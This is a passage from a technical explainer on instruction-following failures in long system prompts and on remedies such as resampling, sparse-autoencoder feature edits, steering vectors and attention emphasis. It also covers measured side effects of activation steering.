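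The score is weaker evidence of conflict than it seems. It rises with list length because each instruction has more partners, nine in a list of ten compared with one in a list of two. Divided by the number of partners, the score is about 0.23 in both cases, so pairs were no more prone to conflict in the longer lists. The score also counts every failure of an instruction that is hard to follow even alone. The experiment therefore shows that lists made up of difficult pairs are harder to follow, but not whether those pairs are difficult because their instructions conflict or because the individual instructions are hard.

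### Narrow rules with wide effects

A model may also apply a rule more broadly than its author intended. The airline's ban on bulleted lists could lead the assistant to avoid numbered steps as well, or to stop breaking explanations into stages. A length limit could cut useful reasoning along with padding. Language models often solve problems by writing out the intermediate steps, so the length limit in Claude Code may have removed notes the model was using, though Anthropic has not confirmed this.

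There is better evidence that a rule about form can damage content. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment in which Mittal added requirements about the form of the answer to various tasks. One model's accuracy on a standard set of school arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to meet such a requirement. The required form may have left no room for working, or the model may have concentrated on the form and neglected the arithmetic. That the model read the rule too broadly is therefore only one possible explanation for the measured fall.

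Extra instructions do not always harm the main task. Jaroslawicz and colleagues had a language model rate the coherence of the business reports, and the ratings hardly dropped as the number of required words grew, except for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the required list.

### Does a ban bring the forbidden thing to mind?

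Developers sometimes suspect that telling a language model not to do something makes it more likely to do it, just as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. The instruction "no bulleted lists" puts the words "bulleted lists" in the prompt. ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users had banned them, which is consistent with this suspicion but could equally be the result of a strong habit.

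Models usually obey simple bans in tests. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o obeyed a ban on given words 95% of the time and a ban on commas every time. It included required words 98% of the time and met an exact character count 62% of the time. In Vasileva's test, models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint. With eight or more constraints, their success rate was still about nine-tenths as high. Kutomanov reports that prohibitions also held up well in Mittal's experiment.

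These figures make a large effect unlikely for bans that are easy to state and check. They cannot rule out a smaller one, because we don't know how often the forbidden words would have appeared without the ban. Testing for one would require comparing three versions of a prompt: one with the ban, one without it, and one that asks for the desired behaviour without naming the undesired one. Until someone reports such a comparison, the idea that naming a behaviour makes it more likely remains a conjecture. The airline could run the comparison itself, with "write in full paragraphs" as the third version.

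### Do stronger models remove the problem?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has guessed that the problem fades with scale, and on some tests it is fading quickly. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 rerun of IFScale. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications, lengthened the lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip. Arize ran some models only a few times and acknowledges that including words is only a stand-in for following instructions in general.

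Arize's test is a poor stand-in for instructions like the airline's. In Vasileva's test, the same GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the 15 models, yet with seven constraints it satisfied all of them in fewer than half of its replies. Twelve of the other models fell below half with three or fewer. Arize counts the share of required words included, so a report can score 99% on 5,000 words and still miss 50. Required words are also among the easiest constraints to satisfy, because the model has to include each one only once. Vasileva found that compliance fell fastest for constraints that a model must track throughout the text, such as a word count. The airline's ban on lists is simpler than a word count, but its instructions on tone and language apply to every sentence.

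Newer models also do better on Vasileva's test. Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied every constraint in 50% of cases, compared with 32% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 did so in 64%, compared with 19% for GPT-5.2. Neither her test nor Eliav's covers models released after the summer of 2026.

Shihipar and Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team at Anthropic had cut the tool's system prompt by 80% for the company's most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable. The team removed examples because the models came up with more varied ideas than the examples suggested. It also removed many instructions of the form "do not do this". Shihipar said that Claude responds very strongly to such instructions and becomes confused when a user or another set of instructions later asks for the forbidden thing. Willison concluded from the conversation that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest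 models' results.

Willison also quotes similar advice from OpenAI for GPT-5.6. In a sample of the company's internal tests on coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66%.

These companies are reporting on their own products. Anthropic's team said it relied on many evaluations but gave no scores. It also removed several kinds of text together, so outsiders can't tell how much the prohibitions mattered. OpenAI's figures also cover several changes at once, including the removal of repeated instructions and examples.

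The reports are still compatible with the gains on load tests. If a rule is wrong on 10% of requests, a weak model that obeys it 60% of the time, regardless of the request, will misapply it on 6% of requests. A strong model that obeys it 99% of the time will misapply it on almost 10%, unless it also recognises the exceptions. Better compliance removes the failures that come from forgetting instructions, but it makes instructions that are wrong for some requests more harmful. Prohibitions could be a particular risk because models keep obeying them under load. This is an inference from separate experiments, and no one has yet tested it directly on the prompts in question.

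Anthropic's remedy, a shorter prompt, gives the newest models more context and fewer hard rules, and relies on their judgement about when a rule applies. Older models still get the full prompt, so Anthropic now maintains different system prompts for different Claude models. A customer who sends simple requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model might also need separate prompts, and would have to test any new line on each model.

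## Can editing internal features fix an instruction the prompt could not?

In late 2024 Benchify, a start-up that used a language model to write software tests, had much the same problem as the airline. Its long system prompt worked for every constraint except a ban on regular expressions. When the company strengthened the ban, the model began to neglect other constraints. Benchify also tried having a second model rewrite the tests, but gave that up too. Adam Karvonen, then an independent consultant, tried to fix the problem inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. He and three co-authors published the work as "Sieve" on Tilde Research's blog in December 2024.

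### Tests that reject correct code

A fuzz test runs software on many automatically generated inputs and checks that each result has some property it ought to have. For example, a fuzz test for a function that turns numbers into prices might feed it thousands of random numbers and check that every result looks like a price.

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes text. The regex `€\d+\.\d{2}` stands for a euro sign, one or more digits, a full stop and two more digits. A test that requires the whole result to match this pattern will report a bug for €1,250.00, because the pattern doesn't allow a comma. This is a false positive, since the function is right. A test that uses ordinary string methods might check only that the result starts with a euro sign, which would accept €1,250.00 but also "€banana".

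Benchify had noticed this trade-off in its own product. The model was much more likely to write a test without false positives when it used string methods, but these tests covered less. The company preferred a weaker test to one that raised false alarms, so it banned regexes.

### Removing a feature only when it fires

An edit of this kind needs a model whose activations its users can read and change. *sieve_coding* describes SAEs that Tilde Research trained for one such model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They cover the residual stream at layers 8, 10 and 12. To keep the result sparse, they retain only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, either 64 or 512. Tilde trained them on a billion tokens of Python code and programming questions in about nine hours on an A100, a data-centre AI chip. The job was small partly because the SAEs had to cover only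 code, and Tilde advises against using them for general purposes.

Once the dictionary exists, someone has to find the features for regexes. A common way is to run the model over code with and without regexes, and to look for features that fire in the first case and stay at zero in the second. While the model writes a new test, a few lines of added code compute the strength of the chosen features at each token. This costs less than running the whole SAE, because the other features don't matter. If a chosen feature is at zero, the model carries on as usual. If the feature fires, the added code shifts the activation vector along the feature's direction before the next layer reads it:

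x′ = x + (f′ − f)d  if f is above zero

x′ = x  if f is zero

Here x is the activation vector, d the direction of the regex feature, f its measured strength, and f′ its intended strength. Setting f′ to zero removes the feature. A reader of Sieve's code described its edit similarly, as a shift along the features' directions by an amount corresponding to their measured strengths.

In the invented airline example, the vector (3, 4, 4) contained "bulleted list" at strength 5, and removing it left (3, 1, 0). A reply that explains a refund without a list might have the vector (3, 1, 0) from the start. Its measured strength of "bulleted list" is zero, so the conditional edit changes nothing. An edit that subtracted (0, 3, 4) from every vector would turn this one into (3, −2, −4), lowering the signal for "step-by-step explanation" from 1 to −2 even though the reply needed no correction.

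The formula also preserves the part of the activation vector that the SAE's dictionary cannot express. The example's features added up exactly to that vector, but a real SAE leaves a remainder, which would be lost if the added code replaced x with the SAE's rebuilt version. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend adding only the change in the features to the original vector, as the formula does. They warn that the result may still be a vector that the model would never produce by itself.

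The edit's success depends on how accurately the encoder detects regexes. The edit misses any regex on which the feature fails to fire, and it may damage tests that needed no repair if the feature fires on other code.

### Why did it beat a better prompt?

Karvonen says that the method convincingly beat the baselines, which included prompting and trained probes. Probes are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to recognise something in a model's activations, in this case regexes. A probe also yields a direction in activation space, so the team could use it as it used the SAE features, both to detect regexes and to steer the model away from them. The probe and SAE methods therefore differed mainly in where the direction came from.

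Anthropic researcher Sam Marks wrote that, if the result was true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that someone had run into in practice. He thought the SAE worked best because good labelled data for regexes were hard to collect, which hurt the probes, and because SAE features allowed finer control with fewer side effects.

The second reason surprised him more. Steering with SAE features often has unintended effects, while a prompt is in ordinary language, so he would have expected a specific enough instruction to control the behaviour. His explanation was that Benchify's instructions were so long and complicated that the model struggled to follow them all, and each repair to the prompt broke something else. Another commenter was less surprised, because the edit acted only when the feature fired, whereas a prompt applies to every input. This second explanation is more useful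 to a team choosing a fix, because it implies that much of the advantage may come from acting only in the failing cases, which a probe or an output check can also do.

Marks was also sceptical about the first reason. He found the data problem "tricky and annoying" but doubted it was a fundamental obstacle. Someone skilled at generating artificial examples could perhaps have trained probes that beat the SAE, and he put the chance that the team had been unlucky with its probes at about 30%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* later gave his doubt some support, reporting that probes built on SAE features did not consistently beat ordinary baselines, even under difficult conditions. Those experiments tested detection on other tasks, so they don't establish whether better data would have improved the regex probes.

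He would also have liked independent confirmation that no simple change to the system prompt could solve the problem, although he expected that none would. Dhruv Pai, one of Sieve's authors, said the team had tried repeating the ban several times at the end of the system prompt and saw no improvement. He called this "very circumstantial evidence".

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale for grading evidence that an edit controls a task. They count a few selected successes as weak evidence, and an improvement over a baseline as moderate evidence if effects on other abilities were also assessed. Stronger evidence requires baselines that had the same chance to succeed, along with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence. Sieve belongs around the middle of this scale. The comparison covered one behaviour at one company, and the doubt about the probes concerns whether the baselines had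 the same chance to succeed.

If Marks was right about scale, a larger model would have followed the ban without any edit. But he wondered whether the method might still help models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

### Throwing away the failures

A simpler fix would have been for Benchify to check each test with a program, which can recognise most regexes, and ask the model for a new test whenever a regex appeared. Several readers of the Sieve post suggested this. Karvonen replied that the team had not considered it, that it was a strong baseline, and that he suspected it would perform well. His claim to have beaten the baselines therefore does not cover this one, which a programmer would probably try first.

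The cost of resampling is easy to calculate. If an attempt fails with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, then on average it takes 1/(1 − p) attempts to get a success. With n constraints that fail independently, an attempt succeeds only if it satisfies them all:

average attempts per success = 1/(1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of constraints | Each fails 10% of the time | Each fails 1% of the time |
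|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

One commenter used this calculation to argue that resampling soon takes many attempts if many constraints are unreliable. With 20 constraints that each fail 10% of the time, the model would have to write an average of 8.2 tests for every one that Benchify could keep. An edit that lowered all 20 failure rates to 1% would reduce that average by about seven, but an edit that lowered only one of them to 1% would reduce it only to 7.5.

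Only one of Benchify's constraints was unreliable, so the first row of the table applies. If the model had used a regex in 10% of tests, resampling would have required 11% more generation. Even at 50%, resampling would only have doubled the amount of generation.

Resampling could take more attempts than the average failure rate implies, because failures cluster. Suppose nine-tenths of requests never lead to a regex and the other tenth always do. The average failure rate is still 10%, but resampling would never end for that tenth. If those requests led to a regex 90% of the time, each would take ten attempts on average. One reader wondered whether regexes were too common at Benchify for resampling to work.

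The amount of text the model has to rewrite also matters. Replacing just the line that contains the regex would take little compute, but Karvonen thought the program would have to replace a whole block of code. By the time a model writes a regex, the earlier code often lacks the imports or variables that another solution would need. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, suggested checking every 100 tokens or so. If a regex had appeared, the program would go back 100 tokens, insert a comment telling the model not to use one, and let it continue. Pai considered this a reasonable baseline but expected the resampling to take a lot of compute, and thought it would be hard to insert the comment usefully. Another commenter disagreed about the compute, because software that keeps its earlier computations does not have to process the prompt again.

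Resampling would suit the airline well. A list can come up in a tenth of requests, and the assistant fails on 30% of those, so they would take 1.43 attempts on average, which adds about 4% more text over all requests. The 97 replies in 100 that contain no forbidden list would stay the same. Customers would wait a little longer, though, because the program must check each reply before showing it. A request for six alternative flights might produce a list nearly every time, so the airline would also need a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as code that turns the list into sentences.

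Karvonen said he was now looking for problems where a program could not measure success by matching text, because he thought steering was most likely to be practical there. A rude tone would be one such problem. On this view, regexes were a convenient test for Sieve because the team could count them, but they were a poor example of when anyone would need Sieve.

Benchify had not put the edit into its product. Karvonen said the company was prioritizing other parts of its system, unrelated to machine learning. The demonstration also ran on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is convenient for experiments but much slower than the software companies use to serve models to many customers. One commenter suggested building the edit into an extra, almost empty layer, so that the faster software could run the altered model without any changes to the software itself.

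### Turning an instruction into a vector

Sieve looked for the unwanted behaviour inside the model, while another approach measures how an instruction changes the activations. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus an instruction, such as to answer in JSON. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences over many pairs. The topic of the request largely cancels out, leaving a direction u for the instruction, which they scaled to length one.

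To steer a new reply, they added a multiple c of this direction at one layer, at every token:

x′ = x + cu, where c = z̄ − x·u

Here x·u is how far the current activations extend along the direction, and z̄ is the average of that value on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 6, the method adds 4 when x·u is 2, adds nothing when it is 6, and subtracts 1 when it is 7. The strength of the edit therefore varies with the text, but the edit still pushes every reply towards the instruction, even where the instruction makes no sense.

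The researchers tested four small models (Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B) on IFEval, a standard set of prompts with instructions that code can check. They ran 163 prompts about format with and without the written instruction. Without it, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With it, the models met the requirement 60% to 90% of the time before steering, and steering notably improved two of the four.

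The experiment with the written instruction is closer to the airline's problem, because the airline's ban is already in its prompt. The vector improved results in two of the four models, so it is a useful supplement at best. The rise from 10% to 30% also shows how much is lost when a vector replaces the written instruction. Some of that loss obviously comes from averaging over the prompts. One instruction told the model to end with a particular sentence, which was different in each prompt, so the average kept the general idea of an ending but not the exact sentence.

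Length was easier to control because it is a matter of degree. The researchers computed a direction for brevity and chose its strength by hand. When they asked Phi-3 for a film plot, it wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. Steering at strength 20 also made the model more likely to follow written limits of one to five sentences. A maker could use this setting instead of a written instruction like Anthropic's 25-word limit, but nobody has tested whether it would do less harm to coding.

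Banning a word needed a different method. Stolfo and colleagues first computed a vector for "do not use this word", but adding it made the forbidden word more likely. Subtracting the vector for "include this word" worked instead. In one example, the user asked about the steps for documenting something in SAP, a business program, and told the model not to use the word "step". The model wrote "By following these steps" anyway, but it avoided the word with steering.

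This is some evidence that a ban leads the model to represent what it forbids. The activations at the end of such a prompt represent the forbidden word strongly, which is unsurprising because the model needs that information to avoid the word. But this doesn't show that a written ban makes the word more likely to appear, because a model that reads the ban can still take the word "not" into account as it writes, while a steered model gets only the vector. The airline should therefore build its vector from requests for bulleted lists and subtract it, rather than build one from its ban.

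To see whether steering made the replies worse, the researchers had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about how well each reply answered the basic request. When the prompt already contained the instruction, steering lowered the scores a little, except in Gemma 2 2B. When it didn't, steering lowered them somewhat more, about as much as writing the instruction into the prompt would have. In a few cases the steered models repeated themselves or produced nonsense. These scores come from requests where the instruction applied, so they don't measure the vector's effect on the other nine-tenths of an airline's requests.

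Steering for two instructions at once, such as a format and a length, improved compliance with both. The researchers applied each vector at a different layer, because earlier work had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed. They expect difficulties when instructions conflict, a problem that prompts also have.

### Building the vector from features

A difference between two averages mixes everything the instruction changes, including effects of its particular wording. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, tried to keep only the relevant features. For each instruction, they wrote six versions in different phrasings and languages, then ran 800 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, through a model and its sparse autoencoder (SAE). They scored each feature by the share of pairs in which it was active only with the instruction. A feature that responds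 only to the English word "translate" should score lower than one that responds to a request for translation in any language.

They kept the 15 features with the highest scores and added all of them to the residual stream, each at its average strength on prompts that contained the instruction:

x′ = x + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₁₅d₁₅

The tasks were translation into three languages, summarising, and including a keyword. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies for strict accuracy, which counted only those that followed the instruction. It also graded them for loose accuracy, which included replies that showed the tested model had understood the instruction but not fully carried it out. He and colleagues report strict accuracy of over 30% across the tasks, and loose accuracy only slightly below that achieved with written instructions. In their more detailed experiments on French translation with Gemma 2 2B,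 strict accuracy was about 25% and loose accuracy between 60% and 70%.

The loose figure is too generous for judging a repair because it includes a reply that announced a French translation and then continued in English. A customer who needed French would call that a failure. By the strict measure, the method usually failed to make the model follow an instruction that can be written in one sentence.

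The experiments are more informative about how instructions are stored. Steering with a single feature never worked, even when that feature clearly responded to text about translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, improved at around ten, peaked at 15, and fell as the researchers added more, up to 30. Features from the last layer gave a loose accuracy of 64%, and those from the layer before it gave 33%. With features from earlier layers, the model tended to repeat itself or write irrelevant text.

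Sieve suppressed a behaviour, while *SAIF* tried to produce one without a written instruction. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict on how much one can do with a few features. To translate a sentence, a model has to recognise the task, choose the language and carry the meaning across, so a vector that supplies only one of these will fail. But preventing a regex may only require removing one thing the model needs to write it. If this explanation is right, feature edits should suit the airline's ban better than its instruction to answer in the customer's language. Nobody has tested this by running both kinds of edit on the same model.

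It is also unclear whether the SAE was necessary. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B replies in. A plain difference between averages scored 84.5 on a measure that combined using the right language with relevance to the question, while the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that an earlier benchmark, in which SAEs steered worse than simple baselines, underestimated SAEs.

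### Later methods

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to improve on instruction vectors. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) examines which activations a vector should come from. Across three models and four kinds of task, changing only this choice made a large difference to success. Vectors worked best when they came from the moment a model is about to produce or continue the wanted behaviour. Whether the behaviour already appeared in the text mattered less. For the airline, this would mean recording activations just before the assistant starts a list. A vector may therefore fail because it came from the wrong activations, rather than because steering cannot produce the behaviour.

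*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains its edits to imitate how a written instruction changes the model's activations. These edits significantly improved on the results of Stolfo and colleagues on IFEval. For several types of instruction, however, training hardly brought the edit closer to the effect of the prompt. Those edits moved the activations along a single direction, which was evidently too simple to reproduce the effect of those instructions.

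Kang and Kim's *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) leaves the instruction in the prompt and makes the model attend to it more. Attention compares a vector for the current token, the query, with a vector for each earlier token, the key. Their method, DIRECTER, multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by a constant, which strengthens those tokens' influence on what the model writes next.

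Too much emphasis on an instruction can spoil the answer, so DIRECTER checks every token. It computes the model's prediction with and without the emphasis, and accepts the emphasised choice only if the unmodified model also gave it a reasonably high probability. Suppose the unmodified model gives its most likely next token a probability of 40%, and the threshold is half of that, or 20%. DIRECTER would accept a different token to which the unmodified model gave 25% and reject one to which it gave 10%. After a rejection, it applies the emphasis to half as many layers and tries again. If nothing passes, it uses the unmodified prediction.

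The check made a large difference on school arithmetic problems that had to be answered in a set format. The table shows the percentages of replies with the right format and with the right answer. PASTA and SpotLight are older methods that also direct attention to the instructions.

| Method | Right format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |
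| PASTA | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| SpotLight | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |

Two of the last four ruined the arithmetic, but a team that measured only the format would have rated all four as equally good. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt did as well as DIRECTER here, but on a test with long documents, the examples did worse than no steering in two of the three tasks. On IFEval, DIRECTER raised the share of prompts with every instruction followed from 73.5% to 78.8%. It slowed generation by about 16%.

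The airline could use DIRECTER to emphasise the one line that its assistant ignores. For IFEval, though, Kang and Kim rewrote the prompts to separate the instructions from the task, and emphasised the instructions as a block. Benchify's trouble began with amplifying a single instruction, and their results don't show how doing that to one instruction out of twenty affects the other nineteen.

So far, companies have used features more for detection than for repair. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that the Japanese technology group Rakuten uses probes built on SAE features in production to find personal information in text. These probes read the model's activations without changing them. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a public desktop program for steering Llama 3 8B by adjusting its features, but in February 2026 the company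 added a note that it had deprecated both the program and its API.

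## What else changes when a model's activations are steered?

Most of the experiments in the last section measured an edit's effect on its target and on one or two other things, such as answer quality. An airline that steered its assistant away from bulleted lists would also want to know whether the assistant had become less polite, less careful or less thorough. Several groups have measured many behaviours at once and found that such side effects are common.

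### Making a direction and adding it

Stolfo and colleagues made directions for instructions by comparing pairs of prompts. The same recipe works for other behaviours:

v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

Here m₊ is the mean activation at one layer with the behaviour, m₋ the mean without it, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Researchers call v the difference-of-means direction. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the activations x:

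x′ = x + αnv

Here n is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer, and α is the strength of the push. When α is 0.02, the push is a fiftieth as long as a typical activation. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. This formula adds the same push at every token, whereas Stolfo and colleagues varied the push with the text.

### Overlapping directions

Suppose a model has one direction for brevity, d₁, and another for bluntness, d₂, and that the cosine between them is 0.3. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A later layer that responds to bluntness reads how far the activations extend along d₂. After a push of 10 along d₁, that reading becomes:

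(x + 10d₁)·d₂ = x·d₂ + 10 × 0.3 = x·d₂ + 3

If the bluntness reading was 4 before the push, it is now 7, even though the push was not meant to make the assistant blunter. In the earlier example, the directions for "bulleted list" and "step-by-step explanation" had a cosine of 0.6.

Consistent with this, *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering a model towards nervousness also increased carelessness, a correlated trait, with an effect 18% as large as the main one. Overlap can also link a fault to a desirable behaviour. A sycophantic model gives in to users who offer no good reason, but a model should still change its answer when a user does offer one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy can also make a model worse at changing its answer for good reasons.

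The cosine between two behaviours' directions depends on the layer. *ORBIT* (2026) reports pairs of tones whose directions were almost at right angles in some layers and strongly opposed in others. Moving an edit to another layer may therefore replace one set of side effects with another.

### Early results from Claude

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported one of the first systematic tests of steering on a commercial model. The company steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, each at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the model on general knowledge, medical research, social bias, abortion and immigration.

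For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the knowledge scores. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

Even within the safe range, features changed answers on seemingly unrelated subjects. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. A team that tested only general knowledge would not have found these effects.

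Anthropic had chosen the features by the texts in which they were active, and concluded that this is a poor guide to what they do when turned up. For example, a team hoping to reduce gender bias might have turned up the gender feature and made the bias worse. Two other features did roughly what their labels suggested. Raising "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. A feature for neutrality also reduced bias in all nine categories, though it may have slightly lowered accuracy.

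The tests were multiple-choice, with ten samples per question, so small changes were hard to separate from noise. The company also studied only 29 features out of millions. It found that off-target changes happen, but could not tell how common they are.

### A table of every behaviour against every other

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common side effects are. They listed 67 behaviours that matter in deployed assistants, such as empathy, thoroughness, asking for clarification, writing tests for code and recognising harmful intent, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B) at a layer near the middle.

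A side effect can only show up in replies to prompts that give the behaviour a chance to occur. A change in empathy, for example, would not be visible in replies to a programming question. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, covering ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), code, questions about documents, upset customers, creative writing and requests that might be harmful.

They first found how strongly they could steer along each direction, positively or negatively, before the text began to degenerate. They then chose five evenly spaced strengths within that range and generated four replies to each prompt at each strength. With 67 behaviours and 96 prompts, this produced about 128,000 replies per model. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

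The result is a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each behaviour the researchers steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. To fill in a cell, they fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores across the steering strengths and averaged the slopes. In an invented example, pushing towards empathy at strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04 gives average thoroughness scores of 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The slope is 5 points per unit of strength, so the total change over the range of 0.08 is 0.4 points.

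Steering reliably changed the targeted behaviour in 52 of 67 cases in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, and the researchers counted side effects only for these. Some of the more than 3,000 pairs per model would look related by chance, so the researchers applied a statistical correction that keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, so steering one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The table shows some of the largest effects in Gemma 3 4B. "Initiative" means offering suggestions that the user didn't ask for.

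| Steering towards | Behaviour that changed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clear explanations of policy | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Solving the customer's problem | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security measures to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |

If an airline steered its assistant to explain the refund policy more clearly, the assistant might therefore also volunteer travel advice. But these figures cover the whole range, from the strongest steering against a behaviour to the strongest steering towards it. A fix would start from no steering and go in one direction, so its side effects should be about half as large, or a little over a tenth of a point for the median pair.

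The scores also depend on the language model used as the judge. A second model agreed closely with it when rescoring a sample of the replies (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). Agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 important behaviours, starting from a language model's draft ratings, and the judge met the required level of agreement on only four. The matrix is therefore good evidence that steering changes many things a language model can detect, but weaker evidence of how much a customer would notice.

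### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix of side effects. It ranges from short, punchy replies limited to what the user asked to replies with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. Many edits with quite different aims moved the model towards one end or the other.

The judge might have given longer replies higher scores for everything, but Ong and colleagues found that length explained at most 19% of the variation in the matrix. In replies generated without steering, the strongest similar pattern accounted for only about 10% of the variance. The judge could evidently tell the behaviours apart, and steering made them change together.

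A team that steers a model for any reason should therefore check early whether the model's replies have become more elaborate or more terse. This won't catch everything, because roughly half of the individual side effects were mostly due to something else. In the two Gemma models, so was most of the change in the main safety behaviours.

### Where the overlap picture fails

Side effects are not always symmetrical, so overlap doesn't fully explain them. The cosine between brevity and bluntness is the same in either order, so if steering towards brevity makes a model blunter, steering towards bluntness should make it briefer. But among the pairs that affected each other both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly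 all of these pairs showed opposite signs again when the researchers retested them.

One way this can happen is that the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction along which later layers recognise it. Here is an invented example in two dimensions:

| Behaviour | Direction that produces it | Direction that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (−0.2, 0.98) | (0.3, 0.95) |

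A push of 10 towards thoroughness adds (10, 0), which raises the uncertainty reading by 3. A push of 10 towards disclosing uncertainty adds (−2, 9.8), which lowers the thoroughness reading by 2. Each push still strengthens its own behaviour. The cosine between the two producing directions is −0.2, so anyone relying on it would expect each push to lower the other behaviour's reading, but the push towards thoroughness raises the uncertainty reading.

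Cosines were poor predictors in the real models too. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine explained about 6% of the variation in side effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen, for behaviours left out when they fitted the prediction. The best of several refined versions explained 23%, but no single version was best for every model, and choosing the best one required measuring the side effects first.

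Developers often check a new steering direction for safety by comparing it with the model's direction for refusing harmful requests, and they treat a low cosine similarity as reassuring. But a higher cosine did not go with a larger measured increase in refusal in any of the three models, so a low cosine is not evidence that an edit is safe. For the same reason, making two directions perpendicular may not be enough to separate the behaviours.

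### Forecasting side effects

Generating and scoring 128,000 replies is too much work for most teams, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects from a model's ordinary behaviour. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, had the judge score them, and recorded the activations at the layer where an edit would act and at one four or five layers later.

From these records they learned two things. For each behaviour, they trained a probe, r, that estimates the judge's score from the activations at the later layer. They also fitted a matrix, W, that estimates the later activations from the earlier ones. To forecast what steering along v will do to a behaviour, they carry v forward to the later layer and see how far it extends along that behaviour's probe:

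forecast = (Wv)·r

A positive number means the behaviour should increase, and a negative one means it should decrease. Because v and r play different roles, the forecast effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty can have a different sign from that of steering uncertainty on thoroughness. The method also works for behaviours that have a probe but no working steering direction.

The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But the raw cosine was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it ranked as largest, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

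The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking behaviours from the largest predicted increase to the largest decrease. Its rank correlation with the measured order was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the raw cosine. This is still far below the 0.79 to 0.91 that the measurements' reliability would allow. The tenth of behaviours that the method flagged included only about a fifth of the largest measured side effects, although it predicted the direction of those correctly at least 90% of the time.

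A simpler method, averaging how much each behaviour had changed under all the other edits, was better at finding the largest side effects. Some behaviours change easily no matter what is steered. The method needs an existing matrix of these measurements for the model, but a team using a popular open model could borrow one. A forecast from either method can help a team decide what to test first, but the team still has to run the tests.

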